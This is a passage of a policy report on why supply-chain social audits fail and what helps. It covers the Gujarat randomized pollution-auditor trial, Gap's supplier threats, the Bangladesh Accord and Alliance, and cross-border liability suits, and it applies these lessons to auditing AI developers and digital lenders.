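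For the book, Kuruvilla and Jinsun Bae also analysed 21,041 audits from 2011 to 2017, using only those they considered reliable. Even these produced few findings on child labour, forced labour, discrimination, harassment or union rights. They averaged fewer than 0.1 findings of forced labour per audit, and Kuruvilla doubts that a two-day visit can detect it. Jenkins (2021), in a review also titled *Private regulation of labor standards in global supply chains*, quotes Kuruvilla's conclusion that there had been "almost no improvement in enabling or distributive rights", such as the rights to join a union and be paid properly.

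This is partly because buyers seldom reward good behaviour. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) matched audit records with purchase orders at a clothing and equipment retailer known for taking labour conditions seriously. The retailer persuaded some factories to improve and dropped those with poor records. But factories that raised their standards got no more orders, and if anything, orders grew at factories where standards had fallen. In terms of the deterrence condition, the retailer penalised very bad conduct but did not reward factories for spending money to exceed the minimum.

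Buyers can also cause the violations. When a brand places an order late, the factory has little choice but to use illegal overtime. The auditor in Myanmar mentioned delivery dates in one report, but her supervisor deleted the lines because a buyer's conduct was outside the scope of the audit.

There are exceptions. Factories supplying one home-products retailer quickly made remarkable progress, according to Kuruvilla's book. In countries covered by Better Work, a factory programme run with the ILO, compliance was significantly better at workplaces with both a union and a collective agreement. Union members are in the factory every day and can see whether a door unlocked for an audit stays unlocked after the auditor leaves.

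### Karachi, Rana Plaza and the workshops outside the audit

In 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed hundreds of workers. Short and colleagues recount that auditors had certified the factory to SA8000 only weeks earlier. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some workers. Both clearly violated the standard, and auditors could have seen them without special equipment or workers' testimony. Victims' groups later brought a complaint against RINA, an Italian certification company.

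The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed the next year, killing 1,134 workers (Riles 2021, *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*). Auditors had visited factories there too, but ordinary social audits are badly suited to finding weak buildings. The auditing firm that supplied Short and colleagues' data had 28 safety indicators: seven on emergency preparedness, five on fire, eight on toilets and eight on the work floor. None of these groups covers structural strength.

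Buyers had been warned before Rana Plaza by the 2005 collapse of the Spectrum Sweater factory in Bangladesh, which killed 64 workers. The owner had added five floors to a four-storey building without engineering plans or permits, and European retailers had audited the factory repeatedly during the construction, according to ISHN's *Fatal flaws of foreign factory audits*. After Rana Plaza, many retailers went well beyond audits and signed a legally binding agreement to pay for fire-safety and structural repairs at their Bangladeshi suppliers.

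Suppliers also evade audits by passing work to factories that buyers don't audit, as Kuruvilla notes. Suppose a factory in Dhaka takes an order for 100,000 shirts and sends 30,000 of them to a workshop with 40 workers. The auditor finds correct wages and clear exits at the main factory. The workshop isn't on the buyer's supplier list or the labour ministry's register, so neither the buyer's auditors nor the ministry's inspectors visit it.

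An auditor could catch this by comparing the number of shirts shipped with the number the factory's machines could have sewn in the hours on its time sheets. That takes time, and a factory could falsify its time sheets to make the figures match. The 1,458 Bangladeshi audits in the 47-country study cannot show how people fare in workshops that buyers do not know about. Similarly, extra labour inspectors in Colombia raised compliance only among registered firms.

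### The case for keeping audits

Defenders of audits can reasonably reply that badly designed audits are weak evidence of what good ones could do. Hugill and colleagues found that suppliers were more likely to improve when the press or campaigners put pressure on them, when buyers took a cooperative approach and when auditors were highly trained. Training also helped more when the buyer was cooperative. A well-trained auditor can explain to a manager how to fix a problem, which matters most at firms that break rules through ignorance. But these are again improvements in audit results, so some may reflect better concealment.

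Buyers who pay more also get better audits. One expert told Human Rights Watch about an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, included interviews away from the factory and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Buyers rarely commission such work unless there is a scandal or the threat of an import ban. ELEVATE itself has said that social audits are not designed to detect forced labour or harassment. On that view, a buyer should use them to check wages and fire exits and find another way to learn about abuse.

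According to Jenkins, who is less optimistic, Kuruvilla wants to reform private auditing because he sees little hope of improvement from anywhere else. Kuruvilla's argument is strongest where enforcement is thin, because in a country with as few labour inspectors as Uganda, a poor audit may be the only inspection a factory gets. But a certificate can do harm if a buyer or an official takes it to mean that nobody else needs to inspect the factory.

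### Whether new laws entrench private audits

Governments in wealthy countries have begun to require companies to report on or prevent abuses in their supply chains. *Twenty-Five More Years of CSR?* (LeBaron, 2026) argues that these laws have strengthened private auditing, although many campaigners hoped they would replace it. In its 2024 statement under Britain's Modern Slavery Act, Amazon reported an expanded audit programme, and Kingfisher, a home-improvement retailer, reported more audits at high-risk sites. US customs guidance also recommends audits to companies that want to avoid a ban on goods made with forced labour or have one lifted.

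LeBaron argues that an audit gives a company something to show a regulator without changing its prices or delivery dates. The auditing firm usually owes no legal duty to the workers, and LeBaron reports that no lawsuit against such a firm had yet led to a finding of liability. Some companies now feed audit results into AI tools that predict which suppliers or regions are risky. If managers falsified the audits, the tools will repeat the error, and people may lose their jobs if a buyer leaves a region because of a bad prediction.

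The evidence for this argument is limited. LeBaron describes the research on private firms as exploratory, and two company statements can't show how much auditing has grown overall. Both statements were made under the British act, which only requires companies to disclose what they do. A law that makes companies liable for harm they should have prevented might give them a reason to want accurate audits. Human Rights Watch recommends that such laws never accept an audit as sufficient proof of compliance. *Measuring Risk-based Human Rights Due Diligence* (Judd and Kuruvilla, 2026) proposes 25 measures regulators could use instead, covering buyers' purchasing practices and conditions at their suppliers.

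A due diligence law for AI could have the same weakness. If a developer could comply by showing that its African customers had passed an audit, the Kampala lender would hire the cheapest firm willing to pass its scoring model. The developer would have its certificates, but the lender would still refuse loans to women who share a phone with relatives.

### Data labelling

Data labelling is the part of the AI industry that most resembles garment manufacturing. Workers in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines tag images, transcribe speech and rate chatbots' answers to train AI models. The AI developer is the buyer and the labelling company is the supplier, so the developer can demand an audit and take its business elsewhere, which a small lender renting a model cannot do. Large AI developers already have supplier codes of conduct that apply to such contractors.

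The garment evidence suggests where such codes will fail. An auditor on a short office visit may confirm the wages on a payroll but is unlikely to notice the distress of someone who spends all day labelling violent images. Content moderators, who do similar work, have gone to court over such distress. Labelling is also easier to subcontract than factory work, because a company can pass tasks to freelancers who work at home on their own laptops. An auditor then has no workplace to visit and perhaps no list of workers to interview.

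Labelling is easier to audit than sewing in one respect, because the software can record when each task starts and ends. A developer with access to these logs could compare them with the payroll and find people who worked eleven hours and were paid for eight. Shared accounts would make the comparison less reliable, so the developer would still need to speak to some workers in private.

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, assesses digital labour platforms and has extended its work to data labelling. It scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and publishes the results. A company gets a point only if there is evidence that it meets the standard, whereas in a factory audit a violation that nobody records counts as compliance. Requiring evidence gives companies a reason to open their records, but a low score may mean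 either bad conditions or missing evidence. Fairwork also depends on outsiders to act on its scores, and the AI developers that buy the labelled data have the most power to do so.

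## Trials that changed who pays auditors and what failure costs

Audit records alone can't show whether auditors would be more honest if someone other than the audited plant paid them, or whether factories would improve if they lost orders for failing an audit. A trial in Gujarat tested the idea about auditors by taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. The evidence on lost orders comes from the clothing retailer Gap, which began threatening to drop suppliers that failed, and from a group of buyers that enforced a safety law in Bangladesh.

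### Gujarat's audit market

Gujarat has had private pollution audits since 1996, when the state's High Court introduced them because government inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor visits each high-risk plant three times a year, measures its water and air pollution, and reports to the state pollution board. The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the board hardly reviewed the auditors' work.

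The low prices of many audits suggested that they were fake. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012) that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $880 at the time). Plants paid about 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

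The trial covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, the researchers and the pollution board changed the rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of a random fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots.
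4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ordered backchecks at some of these plants to compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems.

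| Measure | Plant chooses and pays | Random auditor, central pay, backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that audits wrongly showed as legal (excess over backchecks) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Audit readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors seem to have picked a number slightly below the limit and written it down. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but standard audits led to citations for only 7 percent. The new system removed about four-fifths of the false readings.

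Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Comparisons within the same firm show higher pollution readings at the plants it was randomly assigned, so better auditors don't explain the change. Auditors falsified readings most often for the pollutants that the board was most likely to punish, which is what a client would want, so they weren't just saving effort.

### Whether the plants polluted less

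About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.165 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network whose members ran the trial, reports a 28 percent fall in emissions. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The 0.165 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped.

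The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the board reserved its harshest penalties mainly for extreme polluters. Honest audits seem to have achieved more than the board's extra inspections in the same years.

### The price of a false report

Duflo and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a plant picks the cheapest of three options. It can clean up, accept the penalty that follows an honest report, or buy a false report. The extra price of a false report is

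*chance of catching the auditor × value of the auditor's future business − extra business from a reputation for leniency.*

If auditors have almost no chance of being caught lying, they will charge less for a false report than for an honest one, because false reports attract clients.

The same reasoning applies to an audit of the Kampala lender. To use invented numbers, suppose that correcting its scoring model costs $10,000, that the auditor's future business is worth $100,000, and that $5,000 of that business comes from a reputation for leniency.

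| Situation | Extra price of a false report | Penalty after an honest report | The lender's cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backchecks (1 in 100 chance of catching the auditor) | −$4,000 | $20,000 | Buy a false report |
| Backchecks (1 in 5 chance) | $15,000 | $20,000 | Correct the model for $10,000 |
| Backchecks, but the regulator ignores bad reports | $15,000 | $0 | Accept a bad report and change nothing |

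In the last case, the regulator gets accurate information, but the refused applicants gain nothing. Random assignment helps because a lenient auditor no longer wins clients and the lender can't withhold the fee after a bad report. The lender could still offer a bribe, so backchecks are still needed.

The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors reported more honestly after the bonus began, but this finding compares one year with another and depends on assumptions about how pollution was changing anyway. The fee was also well above the usual price, which could explain some of the improvement. Duflo and colleagues reply that a dishonest auditor could have kept the extra money. That is true, but an auditor who is paid less than a proper audit costs has a strong reason to skip the measurements, whoever assigns the work. A regulator that assigned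 auditors at random but kept the old fee might see less improvement.

The additional cost was modest. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report for the trial's funder, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated it at about $400 per plant per year for proper audits and $180 for backchecks. They advised against saving money by making backchecks very rare and punishments very harsh, because auditors would then have more reason to bribe the people doing the backchecks, and fewer of them to bribe.

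Gujarat's pollution board approved the reforms in 2012 but didn't introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), the funder. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns, however, that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The large improvements in Gujarat occurred during the trial, when researchers assigned auditors at random and controlled the money, so they don't show how well the permanent scheme works.

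### Gap's suppliers before and after the threat

Gap sends auditors to each supplier about once a year. They can record more than 700 kinds of violation, and a formula deducts points for each violation based on its severity and whether the factory has committed it before. A factory fails if its score falls below a fixed threshold.

Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, used this pass mark to study 1,366 factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019. Their regression discontinuity design compares factories just below the mark with those just above it. These factories are much alike, and something as minor as a box left in front of an exit that morning may have determined whether one passed. If those that barely failed do much better at the next audit than those that barely passed, the failing grade probably caused the improvement.

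This works only if factories can't steer their scores to just above the mark. Managers don't know which payslips an auditor will pick, and auditors learn the score only when they enter their findings at the office. Amengual and Distelhorst found no suspicious cluster of scores just above the mark, and factories on either side of it were similar in most respects.

Until 2016, Gap's approach was mostly cooperative. A factory that failed got closer monitoring and more help with its problems, but it rarely lost Gap's business. From mid-2016, purchasing managers also told failing factories that they could lose their orders if they didn't improve. Factories usually got a second chance, and Gap dropped many more of those that failed twice.

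| | Cooperation only, 2010–2014 | Help plus threat to orders, mid-2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of failing on the next score | −1.2 points | +11.6 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −4.0 to +1.6 | +2.8 to +20.4 |

The second effect is 0.8 standard deviations. Failing also made a factory 22 percentage points less likely to fail the next audit. A separate check used visits by Better Work, whose auditors are independent of Gap and generally don't know how Gap calculates its ratings. It also showed no effect before the threat and a large one afterwards, but the later estimate comes from only about 40 audits.

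Factories that passed also received a plan for correcting violations, so the study tests the effect of a failing grade and the extra attention that came with it. Because it doesn't compare help with no help, it doesn't show that helping factories is useless. Gap also kept helping factories after it introduced the threat. The result supports combining help with a threat, which is close to Braithwaite's idea of persuasion backed by a big stick.

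Other things changed at Gap around 2016, including its managers, and it was concentrating its orders on fewer suppliers. Amengual and Distelhorst found no effect among large or long-standing suppliers before the threat, so consolidation is an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out every other change.

Gap also had unusual power over its suppliers. It often bought more than a third of a factory's output, and half of its suppliers had worked with it for over six years. Failing raised the next score by about 26 points among these long-term suppliers but by only 4 points among newer ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Buyers with a small share of a factory's output and a short relationship with it shouldn't expect the same results.

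Even under the threat, factories that failed an audit still averaged 16.3 violations at the next one, down from 21.6. The most serious violations fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per factory. Some of this improvement is probably luck, since a factory that fails on an unusually bad day will tend to do better next time. Gap's audits, like others, are also poor at detecting violations of union rights.

### Safety committees in Bangladesh

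After the Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to set up a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter. The state barely enforced these rules. By mid-2017, only 210 of the 1,549 factories under the government's oversight had a committee, according to J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*.

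The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 North American buyers including Walmart, Target and Gap, decided to enforce the law itself. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* describes a trial in which the Alliance applied its programme first to 41 randomly chosen supplier factories, while another 43 waited. Committee members got two days of training and wrote an action plan. For the next six months, the Alliance checked by phone, email and visits whether they carried it out. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence could eventually lose its orders from all 29 buyers at once.

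The programme raised compliance with the law by 0.22 standard deviations. When researchers visited, 56 percent of committees in the programme had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15 percent of the others. Physical safety improved a little. Workers were more likely to use machine guards and protective equipment, and visits to factory clinics seemed to fall by about 15 percent, although only 62 factories had usable clinic records. Boudreau found no sign that factories paid for the changes by cutting wages or jobs.

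The benefits went mainly to well-managed factories, which Boudreau identified by how often managers met workers to discuss production. The table gives the short-run effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Better-managed factories | Badly managed factories |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.36 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Safety | +0.23 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.27 |

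The difference in compliance is fairly well established, but the difference in safety could be due to chance. Workers in badly managed factories may have become less satisfied because the programme raised hopes that their managers didn't meet. This fall in satisfaction had disappeared by the researchers' last visit, a few months after the intensive checks ended. Compliance was still higher then, but the safety gain had shrunk to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant.

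The Alliance was already pressing factories in every group to repair their buildings, so the trial measures the effect of enforcing one law more closely, not the effect of the threat of losing orders. The results suggest that a threat has limited value where managers can't run a meeting. The Alliance responded by training middle managers.

Boudreau's visits also checked the buyers' own records. The Alliance's files showed a risk assessment by the committee at each of 36 factories that had started the programme, but 13 of them, more than a third, had none. Some factories had faked the document, and in others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance's records were wrong until the visits exposed the errors, even though it wanted the truth and had the power to punish lies.

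### The Accord's binding contract

In 2013, after Rana Plaza, European buyers and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding agreement on factory repairs. Boudreau reports that several American retailers refused to join because of the unions' role and because the agreement exposed buyers to binding arbitration. They formed the Alliance instead.

Unlike an ordinary buyer audit, the Accord had engineers inspect the buildings, published each factory's results and repair progress, and required buyers to stop ordering from factories that refused to make repairs. Unions could also take a buyer to arbitration if it broke its promises, and in 2018 one brand paid $2.3 million to settle such a case. Under an ordinary code of conduct, a supplier can lose its orders but the buyer owes the workers nothing.

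Labour organisations counted at least 128 deaths and 1,866 injuries in Bangladesh's garment industry in the year before Rana Plaza. The Accord later inspected more than 1,600 factories, and by 2020 it reported that they had repaired about 90 percent of the hazards it initially found. Factories had worked under buyers' codes for years before 2013 without making repairs on anything like this scale.

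However, the Alliance reported a similar repair rate of 93 percent when it closed in 2018, although it had worked without unions or the same kind of arbitration. Both groups could cut a factory off from many buyers at once, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories. This threat may have done more to get buildings repaired than the Accord's stronger contract, while arbitration may mainly have made buyers keep their commitments. Both repair rates come from the organisations' own records. Repairs such as fire doors are easier to verify than committee meetings, but the Alliance's errors over risk assessments are a reason for caution.

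A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the Accord's effects from those of everything else that followed Rana Plaza, including new laws, foreign pressure on the government and the Alliance's work. The evidence for the Accord is therefore weaker than the evidence for Gujarat's reforms, although the Accord operated on a much larger scale. Together, the Accord and the Alliance covered 60 to 70 percent of the industry.

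### Who would pay and check an AI auditor

Laws that require AI audits usually let the company choose its auditor. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit of how they meet their duties, including those concerning their algorithms. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't stay for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat's original rules set a stricter limit of three years, but its auditors still falsified their readings.

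From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the developers choose and pay their auditors, the Gujarat results suggest that a ban on financial ties won't be enough. There are also few frontier developers, so an auditor that lost one client could lose much of its income. A state office could collect the fees, assign the auditors and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Each assignment could last a few years, because auditors need months to understand a developer's systems.

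An audit requirement can also fail before an auditor is hired, if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them. Since 2023, New York City employers have had to get an independent bias audit of software that screens job applicants and publish a summary. Wright, Muenster and colleagues looked for these summaries at 391 employers and found 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Because employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers their software, the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

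Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument about AI audits in general. In *Outsider Oversight*, they compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits are unlikely to make AI companies accountable unless the institutions around the audits are carefully designed.

Uganda could apply the Gujarat design to digital lenders through the regulator that licenses them. Each lender would pay an audit fee when it renewed its licence, and the regulator would assign it an auditor at random. Suppose there are 400 lenders, a proper audit costs $5,000, and the regulator backchecks one in five at $3,000 each. The total would be $2.24 million, or $5,600 per lender. A flat fee could ruin the smallest lenders, so the regulator might charge in proportion to the value of their loans.

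Some AI audits would be easier to check than the pollution audits in Gujarat. A plant's pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest backchecker can get different readings. But two teams that run the same 500 loan applications through the same version of a scoring model should get the same or nearly the same scores. The lender would have to keep the applications, and the developer would have to keep the old version of the model available. Otherwise a dishonest auditor could blame any difference on an update.

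The regulator could also test auditors with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economist David Rahman that resembles slipping an extra $20 into a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. In Gujarat this would have meant asking plants to pollute more, which was impractical. For AI, the regulator could do this without harming borrowers by giving auditors a test model it had deliberately biased against people who share a phone, then striking off any firm that approved the model.

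Auditors also need access to the systems they audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs will miss faults they could find with access to its inner workings and documentation. An auditor of the Kampala lender might be able to show from inputs and outputs that women who share a phone get lower scores, but not why.

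Random assignment also needs several competent firms, and poorer countries are short of people who can assess AI. If only two firms can test a scoring model, each will soon learn that the other is checking its work, and they may agree to be lenient with each other. A foreign university could do the backchecks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### Which buyers have leverage

Buyers could also demand audits without waiting for a regulator. Gap's experience suggests looking for a buyer that provides much of the supplier's income and expects to stay for years, but will leave if necessary.

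| Who could demand an audit | What it could withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A donor that funds a clinic's diagnostic software | The next grant payment | Grants often end after a few years |
| A bank or development fund that lends to a digital lender | New capital | It profits when the lender profits |
| A ministry that buys software from a local firm | Payment or renewal of the contract | Officials may favour the firm or need its system |
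| A cloud company that hosts a lender's model | Access to the model | It sells to the lender and would lose revenue |

The bank is probably the most promising enforcer for the Kampala lender, which can't make loans without capital. The loan agreement could require an audit by a firm the bank picks, and let the bank withhold the next instalment until the lender has corrected any serious fault. If several banks and funds used the same terms, the lender couldn't avoid them by going to another funder, just as a factory the Alliance suspended lost 29 buyers at once. But a bank that has already lent millions will hesitate to trigger a default over biased scores. Delaying one instalment is a more believable threat because the penalty is smaller.

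Unlike Gap, a cloud company is the seller, so it loses a customer when it drops a lender. Gap could move its orders to another factory and still have shirts to sell. A cloud company may still drop a lender if the law or bad publicity makes keeping it more expensive than losing it. App stores have similar power over lenders that reach borrowers by phone. Google, for instance, requires loan apps in Kenya to show a central bank licence before it lists them in its Play store. A licence is quick to check, but an app store that wanted proof of fair scoring would need an auditor it could trust.

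A small lender may also resemble Boudreau's badly managed factories. If nobody on its staff can retrain a model or compare refusal rates, it may respond to a funding threat by hiding the problem or by no longer lending to the people affected. A bank that demands an audit could also pay for a few days of technical help, just as Gap kept helping its suppliers after it began threatening them.

### When the supplier is larger than the buyer

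Much of this leverage disappears when a ministry in a poor country buys directly from a global AI company. Suppose the ministry pays $200,000 a year to a company with revenue of $10 billion. The ministry's contract is 0.002 percent of that revenue, whereas Gap often bought over a third of a factory's output. Even 29 such contracts would total less than 0.1 percent. The company might lose more by opening its systems to an outside auditor than by losing all 29 contracts.

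A small buyer can still test its own use of the system. A health ministry can have doctors check a chatbot's answers in Luganda without the developer's permission, unless the contract forbids it. It can then restrict the chatbot to the tasks it does well. To assess the model itself, the ministry would have to rely on audits that larger customers or governments demand. The Illinois audits could help if the developers published enough detail, but the ministry couldn't learn from an audit of catastrophic risks whether the chatbot gives safe advice about malaria.

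The ministry will usually have more bargaining power before it signs than afterwards. In Gap's supply chain, the long-term suppliers responded most to the threat, probably because they had the most to lose. With software, the customer often has more to lose as time passes, because its staff learn the system and its records come to depend on it. A ministry should therefore ask for audit access and the right to export its data while several companies are still competing for the contract. If an open-weight model could do the same job, the ministry could refuse the larger company's terms and still have a system to use.

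## Court cases and laws that hold companies liable at home for harm abroad

A ministry or lender too small to bargain with a foreign AI company may still be able to sue it, and so may the people the company's system harms. The leading cases on liability at home, also called export of liability, concern pollution and forced labour, but a claim over an AI system would face the same obstacles.

### Jurisdiction

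A claimant needs a court with jurisdiction over the company. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued the British mining company Vedanta and its Zambian subsidiary over pollution from a copper mine. Under EU rules that Britain still followed, English courts could not turn away a claim against an English company. The UK Supreme Court thought Zambia was the natural place to hear the claim against the subsidiary, but let that claim continue in England because the villagers might not get justice there. They were too poor to pay lawyers, Zambian lawyers could not work on a no-win, no-fee basis, and few had experience with a case that size.

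Since Brexit, English judges have again been able to decline a case against an English company if another country's courts are clearly more suitable. The appliance maker Dyson relied on this when 24 migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh sued it. The workers alleged that traffickers had brought them to Malaysia and that they endured forced labour, and in some cases beatings, at factories in Dyson's supply chain (*Limbu & others v Dyson*, Court of Appeal, 2024). In 2023 the High Court concluded that Malaysia was the better place for the claim (Peters & Peters, *ESG Enforcement Tracker*, 2026). The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Dyson's appeal.

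Claimants would often have to sue AI developers in the United States, where courts have been less willing to hear such claims. In *Nestlé v Doe* (2021), six men said that traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. The US Supreme Court held that general corporate decisions made in America were not enough for a claim under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over some breaches of international law. Claimants can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but an American judge can send it to a foreign court. In deciding whether to do so, the judge gives less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court than to a local claimant's.

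### Applicable law

A European court that accepts a case will usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. In 2015, a survivor of the Karachi factory fire and three bereaved relatives sued KiK, a German clothing retailer and the factory's main customer, in Dortmund, seeking €30,000 each. In 2019 the court applied Pakistani law and dismissed the claim because the two-year time limit had expired, without deciding whether KiK was liable. KiK had separately agreed in 2016 to pay $5.15 million in compensation under a deal the ILO helped arrange.

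The law of the country where the harm happened can also help claimants. The Bille and Ogale communities in the Niger Delta are suing Shell and its former Nigerian subsidiary in London over oil pollution. The judge must apply Nigerian law and heard from senior Nigerian lawyers at preliminary hearings, according to The Podium Media's *Nigerian king faces Shell in London high court*. Her ruling, the High Court of Justice's *Alame and others v Shell* (2025), settled points of law before the main trial. She rejected Shell's argument that Nigerian law shields the parent company, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *UK court rules Shell liable for legacy oil spills in Nigeria*. Despite that headline, she did not find Shell liable for the pollution.

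### Duty of care

In *Vedanta*, the Supreme Court held that a parent company may owe a duty to people near a subsidiary's harmful activity if it takes over, supervises or advises on that activity. A parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries' safety may also owe a duty, even if it doesn't supervise it. Owning the subsidiary that caused the harm doesn't by itself make the parent liable.

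The Niger Delta case reached the Supreme Court as *Okpabi v Shell* (2021). The High Court and Court of Appeal had both ruled for Shell, but the Supreme Court allowed the claims to continue. It said the lower courts were wrong to hold a mini-trial of the disputed evidence before Shell had disclosed its internal documents. As in *Vedanta*, the ruling established only that the claimants had an arguable case.

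The claim against Dyson went further because an independent supplier, not a subsidiary, ran the factories. The workers also argued that Dyson had unjustly profited from their exploitation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Responsibility without liability* (2026). *Dyson settlement underscores potential global ESG exposure for UK companies* (Modell and Kenny, 2026) explains that a trial due in April 2027 could have clarified when a British company is liable for abuse by its suppliers. But the parties settled in February 2026, and Dyson (2026) denied all liability. The question therefore remains open for AI companies that use outside firms to label data.

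An AI developer's relationship with the Kampala lender is different again, because the lender is its customer. The refused borrowers would have the strongest argument against a developer that had trained the scoring model for Uganda, monitored its results and advised the lender on whom to refuse. Their argument would be much weaker if the developer had only sold access to a general model. Under the reasoning in *Vedanta*, a public promise to monitor customers could also count against a developer, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

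### Proof and cost

The Niger Delta communities suing Shell have spent years arguing about what they must prove. Shell lists 131 alleged spills, 10 in Bille and 121 in Ogale. One High Court decision would have required the claimants to link every spill to particular damage or lose the case. It also kept them from obtaining Shell's documents until the Court of Appeal quashed the decision in October 2024, according to the *Bille and Ogale legal briefing* by Leigh Day, the claimants' law firm.

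Solicitors Journal's *Alame v Shell* reports that in 2026 another judge allowed the Bille claimants to argue that the companies were responsible for all spills in the area between 2011 and 2013, including any that nobody had individually identified. The first claims date from 2015. According to Shell, an 18-week trial of the Bille claims will begin on 1 March 2027, and the Ogale claims are on hold.

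Proof would be even harder for the Kampala borrowers, who never see their scores. They would need the lender's loan applications, the developer's request logs and the version of the model in use when they were scored. A developer that deletes its logs after a month could destroy the best evidence before anyone suspects a fault.

They would also need someone to pay for the case. Even with only 24 claimants, the Dyson litigation was complex and high in value, according to Clifford Chance's *Case management in litigation alleging worker abuse in supply-chains* (2026). English courts limit the costs a winner can recover to an amount proportionate to the sums at stake. If the lender wrongly refused 6,000 women and each lost $150, their combined loss of $900,000 would not justify a case that cost $3 million. If a faulty diagnostic system seriously injured 200 patients and each could claim $100,000,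 a case with the same costs would have $20 million at stake.

Combining many small claims is difficult too. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a data protection claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users, because the claimant had not shown what loss each of them had suffered.

### Remedy

Even when claimants win on jurisdiction, courts seldom go on to rule on liability. The table also includes one of the few claims that did reach a ruling on liability, brought against the mining company BHP over the collapse of a dam in Brazil.

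| Case | Claim begun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vedanta, pollution in Zambia | 2015 | Settled in 2021 without admission of liability |
| Shell, pollution in Nigeria | 2015 | Trial of the Bille claims due in March 2027 |
| KiK, factory fire in Pakistan | 2015 | Dismissed in 2019 as too late |
| BHP, dam collapse in Brazil | 2018 | Found liable in 2025, with damages left to a later stage |
| Dyson, forced labour in Malaysia | 2022 | Settled in 2026 without admission of liability |

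A settlement can pay victims sooner than a trial, and the prospect of having to settle gives a company some reason to be careful. But a settlement creates no precedent, so lawyers for the next group of workers will have to argue from the beginning that a British company owes a duty to its suppliers' staff.

### Due diligence laws in France and Germany

A due diligence law requires a company to look for, prevent and remedy harm in its supply chain, so a regulator or court can act without first deciding whether the company owed a duty to a particular victim. France passed the first broad law of this kind in 2017. It requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a vigilance plan that covers their subsidiaries and established suppliers. Campaigners and unions can ask a judge to order a better plan. Victims can claim compensation under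 ordinary French civil law, but they must prove that the company's failure caused their injury.

The first ruling on the merits came in December 2023, when a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, including its risk assessment. The court awarded no damages to injured workers. A better assessment may prevent harm, but a company can also comply by revising its plan without changing its practices.

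Germany's law took effect in 2023 and since 2024 has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. A federal agency enforces it and can fine the largest companies up to 2 percent of turnover. The law expressly creates no new right to sue, but victims keep any rights they already had. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the reporting duty and limit fines to serious breaches.

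### The EU directive after the 2026 amendments

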